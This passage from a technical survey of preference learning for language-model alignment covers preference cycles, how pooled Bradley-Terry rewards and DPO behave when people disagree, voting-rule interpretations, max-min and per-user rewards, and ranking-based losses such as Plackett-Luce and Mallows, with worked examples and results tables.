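If cycles are mostly errors, it makes sense to clean the data and keep the single score. Yu and colleagues collected Qwen2.5-Max's comparisons of answers from 14 models, reordered the answers within each cyclic group by number of wins, and deleted every comparison that contradicted the new order. This removed about 20% of the data. They then trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once on the full data and once on the cleaned data. The share of answers in cyclic groups was 64% for the first judge and 51% for the second. Deleting a random 20% instead had little effect.

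The judge trained on cleaned comparisons agreed with human annotators 67.1% of the time, against 66.5% without cleaning, a difference of roughly four questions on a test set of about 650. Training a judge on orderly comparisons therefore makes its verdicts more orderly but hardly brings them closer to what people prefer. The small gain suggests that the deleted comparisons contained little useful information about what the majority of people prefer.

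Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, also focused on improving the data and kept the standard objective. They started with 40 million preference pairs, used human annotators and language models to select 26 million, and trained eight reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss alone. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. Bad labels evidently limited reward models more than the Bradley-Terry formula did, at least on these tests. But the benchmarks test whether a model picks the right answer from a pair or a small set, so a model can score well even if the underlying preferences contain cycles.

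Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a language model contains several consistent orderings and that a different one may decide each comparison. Pooling the choices can then produce a cycle, as voting can. To test this, they had seven open-weight models compare all pairs from four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in a traffic dilemma, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. They repeated each comparison with four prompt wordings and with the items in both orders.

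Their first test measures how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. They compared the shortfall with simulations in which items have a single order and the probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two items' overall win rates. In nearly all cases, the real shortfall was larger than sampling noise could explain. This was still true when they looked at one prompt wording and one presentation order at a time. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

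The test shows that the inconsistency has a pattern, but not that the pattern comes from several orderings. To test that explanation, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models and predicted pairs left out of the fit. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the traffic dilemmas and half-lives. They did not compare it with a model that can represent cycles directly, so the pattern could also come from a judge that applies different criteria to different pairs.

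The results on factual questions suggest that an ordering is not always a coherent set of values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet four of the seven models needed several orderings for them. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The errors follow a pattern but don't express a point of view, and a developer would want to correct them. For human votes on the traffic dilemmas, the same method found a main ordering, with 59% of the weight, that favors protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, that favors protecting doctors and executives. Those votes come from many people, so the orderings may well belong to different groups of voters.

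### What data would separate the explanations?

The most useful data would come from the same people judging all three pairs in a triple several times, with enough time between sessions to forget their earlier choices. The explanations predict different results for this test.

If a person has one fixed ranking but makes random errors, cycles appear within single sessions but disappear when that person's choices are averaged over many sessions. If a person's ranking is consistent within each session but changes between sessions, no single session contains a cycle, but the averaged choices may. If a person weighs different qualities when comparing different pairs, the same cycle recurs in the same direction in each session.

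Some cycles, like the preferences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, are too strong for any mixture of rankings to produce. Each ranking contradicts at least one link of a cycle, so three equally strong links can have a probability of at most 2/3 each. If one person preferred A to B, B to C and C to A 80% of the time each, neither a mixture of rankings nor random slips around a fixed order could explain it.

The same test works for language models, which can repeat a comparison thousands of times. For people, it would also show whether a majority cycle comes from individuals with consistent preferences or from individuals whose own choices form cycles.

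## What does a single reward learn when people disagree?

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 2 points of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 8 points. On average, B is better by 2 points, since 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2 = 2. But a reward model trained on everyone's choices together gives A the higher score. This happens even though two answers cannot form a preference cycle and each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that person's own utilities.

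People in the larger group pick A with probability σ(2), or 88%. People in the smaller group pick it with probability σ(−8), or 0.03%. In the pooled data, A therefore wins this share of comparisons:

0.6 × 0.8808 + 0.4 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.5286.

The fitted score of A is higher by log(0.5286/0.4714), about 0.11.

The error arises because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. A 2-point preference raises the chance of picking an answer from 50% to 88%, so another 6 points can add at most 12 percentage points. If the smaller group preferred B by 80 points instead of 8, A would still win 53% of comparisons. If everyone's preferences were ten times weaker, they would fall on the steep, almost straight part of the curve. A would then win only 45% of comparisons, and the reward would favour B, as the average does.

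A better algorithm could not fix this with the same data. A population where everyone prefers A by 0.11 points would also choose A 53% of the time, and for them A is better on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

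One example of the harm is a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

Average utility isn't obviously the right goal either. In the Bradley-Terry model, preferring B by 8 points means picking A about once in 3,000 comparisons. A very careful labeller with a mild preference would make the same choices as one with a strong preference, so adding up points across people assumes that consistency measures how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

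### Ranking answers by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if labellers compare all pairs equally often, pooled training on more than two answers produces scores that rank the answers by their average win rates. This is the same ranking as the Borda count, an old voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it.

The proof uses the fact, also used in the earlier examples, that each answer's predicted wins under the fit add up to its actual wins. If we count each answer as winning half the time against itself, the predicted average win rate of an answer with score s is the average of σ(s − r(b)) over all answers b. This average is the same increasing function of s for every answer, so an answer with a higher win rate always has a higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the result requires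 a reward model that can give any answer any score, and that no reward linear in fixed features can always reproduce the Borda order.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so pooled training favours red even though three of the five people like blue best.

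Red is a defensible compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second and two people rank blue last. Green's effect on the result is harder to defend. If nobody had compared green with anything, blue would have beaten red by 3 to 2. The rule also rewards lying, a known weakness of the Borda count. If two of the three people who like blue best falsely put red last, red drops to 5 points and blue wins.

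*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small change in how often answers are sampled for comparison can change how DPO ranks them. In one example, two equally common types of user disagree about two answers, and a third answer makes up 2% of the answers sampled. Raising its share to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two, even with infinite data and no change in the average utility of any of the three answers.

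They looked for the same effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using utilities they estimated for groups with different political leanings. For 306 questions, or 20%, some change in how often each option appeared would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136, some change would alter the top choice. The surveys reflect real political disagreement, but their options are not answers from a language model.

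### How much disagreement distorts the scores

Shirali and colleagues also derive an approximation for the gap between pooled choices and average utility. Let Δ be the utility difference between two answers for a randomly chosen user, and let m be its average. The pooled probability of preferring the first answer is then

E[σ(Δ)] ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · Var(Δ).

The second derivative σ″ is negative when m is positive and positive when m is negative, so disagreement pulls the pooled probability towards 50%. Because it pulls harder on some pairs than on others, it can change the order of the answers. The approximation works only for moderate disagreement. With preferences a tenth as strong as in the 60/40 example, it gives 45.3%, close to the true 45.4%. For the original example, where the variance is 24, it gives an impossible 108%.

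Adding this term to the DPO loss requires estimating the variance, which is impossible from anonymous choices alone. Knowing which two choices came from the same person is enough, because people who differ from the average do so repeatedly.

A second method recovers the average exactly, by asking one person of each type about every pair and keeping only the comparisons on which they all agree. Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the log-odds that a unanimous panel prefers A equal the sum of its members' utility differences. If three people on a panel of five prefer A by 2 points and the other two prefer B by 8, the sum is 3 × 2 − 2 × 8 = −10, so unanimous panels almost always choose B, the better answer on average. But this panel would be unanimous only about once in 590 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any direct loss that reliably yields the right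 policy must discard the comparisons on which people disagree.

An experiment tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length conversations. Ordinary reward learning correctly ordered 89.6% of test pairs by average utility, compared with 93.9% with unanimous labels. For DPO, unanimous labels raised the figure from 67.4% to 71.7%. These labels came from simulating choices for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

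### From a narrow majority to one answer

The reward's mistakes are small when its scores are nearly equal, but training can magnify them. If 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer B, the fitted scores differ by 0.04, but maximising the reward without a penalty produces a policy that always gives A.

The KL penalty reduces this effect. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the trained policy again matches the split among people at τ = 1, but it gives A 60% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 98% of the time at τ = 0.01.

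The penalty also carries over the reference policy's biases. If π_ref gives A only 1% of the time, the trained policy with τ = 1 still gives A only about 1% of the time, even though most people prefer it. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this bias preference collapse, in which the policy almost entirely ignores one side. It can happen even when the reward model is perfect. When they sampled pairs of answers from their reference models, one answer was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, because each added token lowers a text's probability.

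Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. The policy maximises the average of r(x,y) − log π(y | x), which gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x,y)), regardless of the reference policy. On its own, this failed badly for OPT-1.3B, a small language model. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, rose from about 7 to 2,344, a sign that it was producing nonsense. They therefore kept the KL penalty for answers that are improbable under the reference policy. They measured how far each trained model's choice between two answers diverged from the probabilities implied by the reward model. This divergence fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

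A policy that matches the reward model still reproduces its errors, so this method would give A 53% of the time in the 60/40 example. Matching is also not always desirable. If 49% of labellers prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a developer would not want the model to give that answer nearly half the time.

### Why does pooling work as well as it does?

RLHF produces useful models despite these problems. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how developers collect data. Usually only one person judges each pair of answers, because a second labeller would double the cost. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so an answer's average win rate depends only on how many rivals it beat. Ranking answers this way is the Copeland rule, another voting method. If someone has judged every pair, a Condorcet winner in the data, which beats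 every rival, always gets the highest score.

The guarantee applies to the recorded verdicts, which can differ from the population's preferences. In the colour example, blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, so it is the population's Condorcet winner. If one randomly chosen person judges each pair, blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Red wins both of its comparisons with probability 40%, because everyone prefers it to green. In the remaining 24% of cases, the verdicts form a cycle. So red is more likely than blue to be the winner in the data. A reward model is also trained on many prompts at once. If similar disagreements recur with different labellers, it in effect averages over people again.

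For datasets with several labellers per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair, then training on the result as a single choice. Blue then beats two rivals, red beats one and green beats none, so blue gets the highest score. However, a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. When the majority verdicts contain no cycle, the loss also keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow, so the size of a gap depends on when training stops, not on how divided people are. In the 60/40 example, the vote would strengthen the preference for A, even though A is the worse answer on average. Xiao and colleagues also find that standard RLHF fails a condition they call group preference matching, which concerns fairness between subgroups.

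### A model that follows a random labeller

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe how pooling affects each person. They assume that every question is a choice between two answers, that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same fixed features, and that the model meets the same mix of questions in training and in use. Under these assumptions, each person fares exactly as well under the trained model as they would if a labeller, drawn at random for each question, chose the answer.

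This follows from the same property of the fit as the Borda result. At the best fit, predicted and actual choices agree on average when each comparison is weighted by the difference in features between its two answers. Since everyone's utility is built from those features, everyone's average utility is the same under the predicted choices as under the actual ones.

In the 60/40 example, a random labeller picks A 53% of the time. If a model gives A at that rate instead of flipping a coin, each person in the larger group gains 0.06 points on average and each person in the smaller group loses 0.23, so the population average falls by 0.06. If the model always gave B, each person in the larger group would lose 1 point relative to the coin flip and each person in the smaller group would gain 4, so the population average would rise by 1.

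People who label more questions have more influence over this lottery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that a reward trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors does not express society's preferences. By choosing the labellers, the developer also decides how much each person's preferences count, usually without intending to.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that nobody gains by lying in this setting if labellers always pick the answer they prefer. People can gain by lying under the Borda count, as in the colour example, where two people lied about red and green to change which of three colours came first. In this setting, the model chooses between two answers in proportion to the votes, so a false vote only makes the voter's preferred answer less likely.

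### Scores with a spread

Several methods keep rewards but stop treating the population as one person. The least demanding, distributional preference learning, needs no information about labellers. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to give each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability of preferring y to y' is

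Φ((μ(y) − μ(y')) / √(s(y)² + s(y')²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the other version, the model spreads probability over a fixed list of scores. Both learn by maximum likelihood, as an ordinary reward model does.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Labellers chose the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the training data did not show which criterion applied. The researchers measured how often each model scored the harmful answer higher in response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The cautious variants score an answer by the 1st percentile of its range of scores instead of the mean.

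| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

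Both versions that learned a distribution did worse on jailbreaks than the single score until the researchers scored answers cautiously. In the mean-and-spread version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use such a drop to detect that a dataset mixes different standards. The experiment tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

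The method's assumptions limit how the spread can be interpreted. The formula treats the scores of the two answers as independent draws, although the same person judges both. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimators cannot recover the variance in people's utility differences from anonymous data, so the estimated spread depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution. Cautious scoring can also let a small minority veto an answer, because an answer that 2% of people hate has a very low 1st-percentile score.

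### A reward for each user

A user-conditioned reward takes the user u as an extra input, and training minimises

−log σ(r(x,y_w,u) − r(x,y_l,u)).

In the 60/40 example, such a model could learn the 2-point and 8-point preferences separately and give each user the answer they prefer. Shirali and colleagues point out that personalized answers are a bad idea where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. To train one policy for everyone, they suggest averaging the separate rewards, relabelling the comparisons with the average and running DPO on the new labels. This method uses all the data, including disagreements, but requires training and storing a reward for each type of user.

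Wojtowicz and colleagues applied a simple version of this idea to Community Alignment, a dataset of human preferences between language-model answers. They converted each answer into 15 interpretable features, fitted 15 weights for each of 2,387 annotators, and calculated how each annotator would fare under different ways of combining the rewards. Both ordinary pooled training and maximising average utility left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would.

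Learning a separate reward for each person requires enough choices from that person, and a new user has made none. Strong preferences are also hard to measure from choices. Someone who prefers an answer by 5 points picks it 99.3% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 8 points picks it 99.97% of the time. Over a hundred repeated choices, the person with the 5-point preference has about an even chance of never picking the other answer. If that happens, their choices look just like those expected from the person with the 8-point preference.

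### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits one reward r_g for each group g and trains a single policy to maximise

min over g of E[r_g(x,y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The policy improves only by raising the lowest average reward among the groups. A large group can no longer outvote a small one, because group size does not appear in the objective.

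Shirali and colleagues criticize this objective for depending on an arbitrary choice. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of one group's scores fits the data equally well. In the 60/40 example, let the larger group score A at 2 and B at 0, and the smaller group score A at 0 and B at 8. Each answer's lowest score is then 0, so they tie. Adding 1 to the larger group's scores makes B better, while adding 1 to the smaller group's scores makes A better. Averages do not have this problem, because adding a constant to one group's scores raises every answer's average equally.

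Fixing a common baseline removes the ambiguity. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's utility relative to a coin flip between the two answers, then maximise average utility on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. Setting the floor as high as possible gives max-min protection as a special case. The solution maximises a weighted average, with extra weight for the people the floor protects. With only the two answers of the 60/40 example, a floor of zero forces the model to give each answer half the time, because any other split leaves one group below the coin-flip baseline. With many questions the model has more options, because a group's loss on one question can be offset by a gain on another.

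On Community Alignment, floors removed the worst outcomes but lowered average utility, and stricter floors lowered it more. The loss came from protecting a few annotators whose preferences conflicted with those of many others.

The result also depends on how people are grouped. If the whole population is one group, max-min is the same as maximising average utility. If each person is a group, max-min maximises the utility of the least satisfied person. Developers rarely record the group memberships that would matter, such as income in the Pell Grant example. Hidden groups can't, in general, be inferred from choices between two answers, and Raheja and Pochhi report that inferring them takes rankings of at least three.

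## What does ranking several answers add to comparing two?

A ranking of three answers links several choices to one person. Three entries in an ordinary preference dataset may come from three different people, and the data usually don't record who made each choice. Having several linked choices from each person makes it possible to find hidden groups of people with different preferences. Rankings also provide more training signal per prompt, although most methods that use them still give each answer a single score.

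### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. It is the Luce model behind the earlier result on cycles, with exp(r) as an answer's weight: the judge fills each place in turn, choosing among the remaining answers in proportion to their weights. For K answers ranked from y₁ down to y_K,

P(y₁ ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = ∏ᵢ exp(r(x,yᵢ)) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(r(x,yⱼ)).

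Suppose three answers have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The judge picks the first answer from all three with probability 4/7, then the second from the remaining two with probability 2/3. The ranking 1-2-3 therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38. The reverse ranking has probability 1/7 × 2/6, or about 0.05. With two answers, the judge makes only one choice, and the product reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

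Rankings also fit into DPO, because the term τ log Z(x) cancels at every stage, as it does for pairs. With the DPO score sᵢ = τ log(π(yᵢ | x)/π_ref(yᵢ | x)), the loss for one ranking is

−Σᵢ log [exp(sᵢ) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(sⱼ)],

which for two answers is exactly the DPO loss. The original DPO paper already sketched this version in an appendix, as de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) note in *Follow the Winners*.

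### From all pairs to whole lists

Tang and Feng (2025) recount in *Beyond Pairwise* that OpenAI's labellers ranked several answers per prompt for InstructGPT, and the company then split each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs. Standard training treats these as six independent choices, although a person who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. In the example with weights of 4, 2 and 1, multiplying the three Bradley-Terry probabilities gives the ranking 1-2-3 a probability of 4/6 × 4/5 × 2/3, or 0.36, close to the Plackett-Luce value. But the pairwise model gives an 18% probability to the two cyclic outcomes, which cannot occur in a ranking. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, argue that ignoring these links within a ranking makes pairwise training statistically less efficient.

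Later methods trained the policy on ranked lists. RRHF (2023) compares each answer's average log-probability per token, ℓ. For every pair in which the ranking places yᵢ above yⱼ, it adds max(0, ℓ(yⱼ) − ℓ(yᵢ)) to the loss. This penalty is zero once ℓ(yᵢ) reaches ℓ(yⱼ), so it does not widen the gap further. A second term trains the policy to imitate the best answer. PRO, also from 2023, includes an imitation term too but uses the Plackett-Luce loss with ℓ as the score, so wider gaps continue to reduce the loss.

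LiPO (2024) returned to pairs but multiplied each pair's DPO loss by how much swapping the two answers would change normalised discounted cumulative gain, a ranking metric from web search. This metric divides the value of the answer in position p by log₂(1 + p), so mistakes near the top lower it more. For the same difference in quality, swapping first and second place changes the metric about eight times as much as swapping fourth and fifth. Permutative preference alignment trains on a smooth approximation of the metric, because the exact metric changes only in jumps and so gives no gradient.

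### A loss that depends only on order

Tang and Feng's framework, ranked choice preference optimisation (RCPO), covers many such losses. A developer picks a statistical model of how people choose from a set, inserts the DPO score and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. The feedback can be a single favourite, an ordered top two or a full ranking. Under Plackett-Luce, an ordered top two uses only the first two factors of the product.

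Their strongest results come from a Mallows model, which starts from one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. In their version, the probability that a person picks an answer as the best of n is

φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1)),

where d is the number of answers above it in the central ranking. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how widely choices scatter. With φ = 1/2 and three answers, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the same as for Plackett-Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1. The two models differ on pairs. Plackett-Luce predicts that the first answer beats the third 80% of the time, while the Mallows model predicts 67% for every pair, because only the order matters.

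Maximising this likelihood means minimising the number of answers that the policy scores above the chosen one. A count gives no gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each step in it with a sigmoid. For the chosen answer y_w, the loss becomes

−log φ(x) · Σᵢ σ(sᵢ − s_w),

with the sum over the other answers. Prompts on which choices scatter less have a lower φ and count for more. The contribution of each pair has an upper limit, unlike in DPO. While DPO pushes hardest on the pairs it has most wrong, the Mallows loss pushes hardest on close pairs and almost ignores the most wrong ones. This protects the policy from mislabelled data, but it also weakens the correction when the label is right and the policy is badly wrong.

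Tang and Feng trained three models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with up to five answers per prompt. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. These are their win rates in percent:

| Base model | Training method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
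| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO, pairs | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mallows, pairs | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mallows, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | DPO, pairs | 58.0 | 56.1 | 59.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Mallows, top two | 55.6 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
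| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO, pairs | 23.3 | 19.9 | 16.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mallows, top two | 29.6 | 37.6 | 16.9 |

On Llama, the Mallows model with top-two feedback beats DPO by 13 points in raw win rate but by less than one point after length control. On Gemma, it loses to DPO after length control. Longer answers may therefore explain much of the raw gain on these two models, though on Mistral a 6-point lead remains after length control. The choice of loss also matters more than the number of ranked answers in this experiment. Switching from DPO to the Mallows loss raises Llama's raw win rate by 8.5 points with pairs alone, and top-two feedback adds another 4.3. DPO does worse when trained on all the pairs from a longer list.

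Every ranking came from the scores of a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy learns an existing score better from ranked lists than from pairs. It cannot show whether lists capture preferences that a single score misses.

### Wrong rankings

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, address errors in the recorded rankings. They assume that each ranking deserves only partial trust and minimise

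(1 − ρ) · loss(recorded ranking) + ρ · loss(worst possible ranking),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of distrust. Five answers have 120 possible rankings and ten have 3.6 million, but finding the worst one only takes sorting. The Plackett-Luce loss adds up the log of the total remaining weight at each stage and subtracts the scores themselves, whose sum is the same for every ranking. The total stays large for longest if the heaviest answers come last. The worst ranking therefore lists the answers from the lowest current score to the highest.

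With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the loss is 0.97 for the ranking 1-2-3 and 3.04 for its reverse, so the combined loss with ρ = 0.1 is 1.17. Widening the gaps between the scores lowers the first loss but raises the second, which discourages overconfidence. If the policy currently ranks the answers in exactly the reverse of the recorded order, the recorded ranking is the worst case and the correction has no effect.

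Wu and colleagues report that the method largely preserves performance when labels are clean and helps when they are noisy, most when errors affect the top of the list. In on-policy training, where a reward model ranks the policy's own answers, they found that the method made larger groups of answers more reliable and improved scores from both the reward model and a GPT-4 judge.

Haldar and colleagues replace the ranking probability. Their method, f-RPO, uses the rankings to build two distributions of answers, one weighted toward high-ranked answers and the other toward low-ranked ones. It then trains the policy so that the policy's DPO scores separate the two distributions as well as possible. The method measures this separation with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes KL, and each choice of f gives a different loss.

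Take three ranked answers and the version based on total variation, which measures how much probability two distributions do not share. With Haldar and colleagues' weights, the loss is

−½ [⅔ σ(s₁) + ⅑ σ(s₂) − ⁷⁄₉ σ(s₃)].

Training pushes the top answer's probability up, the bottom one's down, and the middle one's slightly up. With two answers, the loss simplifies to −½ [σ(s₁) − σ(s₂)]. Unlike in DPO, each score enters the loss separately, so the loss depends on how far each answer's probability has moved from π_ref, not only on the gap between the two scores.

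Haldar and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, a better answer never has a lower score than a worse one. The proof assumes that every answer has a true utility, which rules out preference cycles. They report that the versions based on total variation and reverse KL consistently beat both Plackett-Luce DPO and the Mallows version of RCPO in tests on lists of five answers, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A Skywork reward model again produced the rankings, and they kept only lists with clear gaps between neighbouring scores. Human rankings of similar answers would be noisier than these.

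### What happens when two answers are nearly the same?

Plackett-Luce gives each answer one score, so it cannot represent a Condorcet cycle, and neither can a Mallows model with one central ranking. Plackett-Luce also assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an answer to a list leaves the odds between the others unchanged. The odds of picking A over B are exp(r(A))/exp(r(B)), which depends only on the scores of A and B.

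Plackett-Luce can mispredict choices when some of the answers are near-duplicates. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic example from 1960 about red and blue buses, and the same problem arises with emails. Suppose half of all people prefer a polite email to a blunt one, and the other half prefer the blunt one. Now add a second polite email that differs from the first by one word. Plackett-Luce, fitted to pairs, gives all three emails equal scores and predicts that two thirds of people will pick a polite one. But the people who like politeness would split between the two polite emails, so each would get a quarter of the choices and the blunt email would still get half.

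The scores also depend on the form of the question, even when the labellers and their preferences stay the same. If labellers name only their favourite, the best fit scores the blunt email 0.69 higher than each polite one. If they compare pairs, all three scores are equal. If they rank all three emails, the blunt one scores about 0.25 lower than each polite one, because half of the rankings put both polite emails above it. Sampling several answers to one prompt from a policy often produces near-duplicates, so developers who train on such lists should remove the near-duplicates or use a model that allows for them.

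Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study a model of the second kind, the correlated probit. Each person's utilities for the answers come from a joint normal distribution, so the utilities of similar answers can rise and fall together. Pairwise comparisons don't give enough information to fit this model. For example, if all average utilities are equal, every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the correlations. If people in the same case pick a favourite from three answers, a split of 25, 25 and 50 shows that the first two are close substitutes. The researchers prove that choices from three answers determine all the averages and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale.

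### How three answers reveal hidden groups

Suppose half of users like long answers and the other half like short ones just as strongly. Their choices cancel out in any comparison, so each answer wins 50% of the time. A population that doesn't care about length would produce the same data. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this kind of example to prove that one pairwise choice per person can't identify the groups, even with infinitely many people.

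Adding a third answer can show whether users are divided or indifferent. Suppose users choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, and each step up in length adds 2 points for half of them and subtracts 2 points for the other half. Each user then picks the medium answer with probability 1/(e² + 1 + e⁻²), or 12%, and the long and short answers each get 44% of all choices. Indifferent users would pick each answer a third of the time, so the medium answer's low share shows that the population has two opposed groups.

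Chidambaram and colleagues apply a general theorem from economics, which shows that one choice among three answers from each person is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that there are infinitely many people and that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The answers must also vary enough in those features, and which answers people see must not depend on their preferences. Having each person compare many varied pairs also works, but the number of pairs must grow with the number of features, which is large for a realistic reward model.

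To use such data, Chidambaram and colleagues train several policies at once with EM-DPO, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, based on how well each policy predicts that person's choices. The second trains each policy on all the data, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to its group.

They tested it with simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user made a single choice among short phrases. For the two opposite types, the best policy in the set predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices correctly after training on pairs, and 58.4% for both after training on choices among three. For the third type, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Choices among three therefore partly revealed the opposite types, but accuracy was much higher, at 71% to 77%, when policies were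 trained with the true types known and more data.

In a second test, each simulated user followed the opinion polls of Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan and answered 32 questions, so comparing pairs of answers could be enough. Average accuracy was 73.0% for a single DPO policy, 73.5% for EM-DPO and 74.0% when the users' countries were known. Knowing the groups added only one percentage point, so finding hidden groups doesn't always improve accuracy much.

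A developer may still want one policy for everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the policy that minimizes the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is the reward it loses compared with its own best policy. Unlike the lowest reward in max-min training, regret does not change when someone adds a constant to a group's scores.

### Mixtures of rankings

With more groups, three answers may not be enough. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. The two populations give the same rankings of any three of the answers. They differ only in whether the people who put A above B also put C above D, which can't be seen from rankings of three answers.

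They show that, in general, rankings of m answers cannot identify a mixture of k Plackett-Luce models if m is at most 2k − 1. Two groups therefore need lists of at least four answers, and four groups need at least eight. This requirement is stricter than that of the theorem Chidambaram and colleagues use, because it applies to each set of answers separately, with free scores for every group. In the theorem, each person's feature weights are the same for every prompt, so different prompts provide evidence about the same weights.

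MoPLEx fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models with the same two alternating steps as EM-DPO. It lengthens short lists by generating more answers with the base model and placing them, unordered, below the human-ranked ones. Scoring every answer with every model in the mixture takes a lot of compute, so MoPLEx calculates exact scores for a few answers and estimates the others from the gradient. The estimation error stayed below 5% for models of up to 34 billion parameters.

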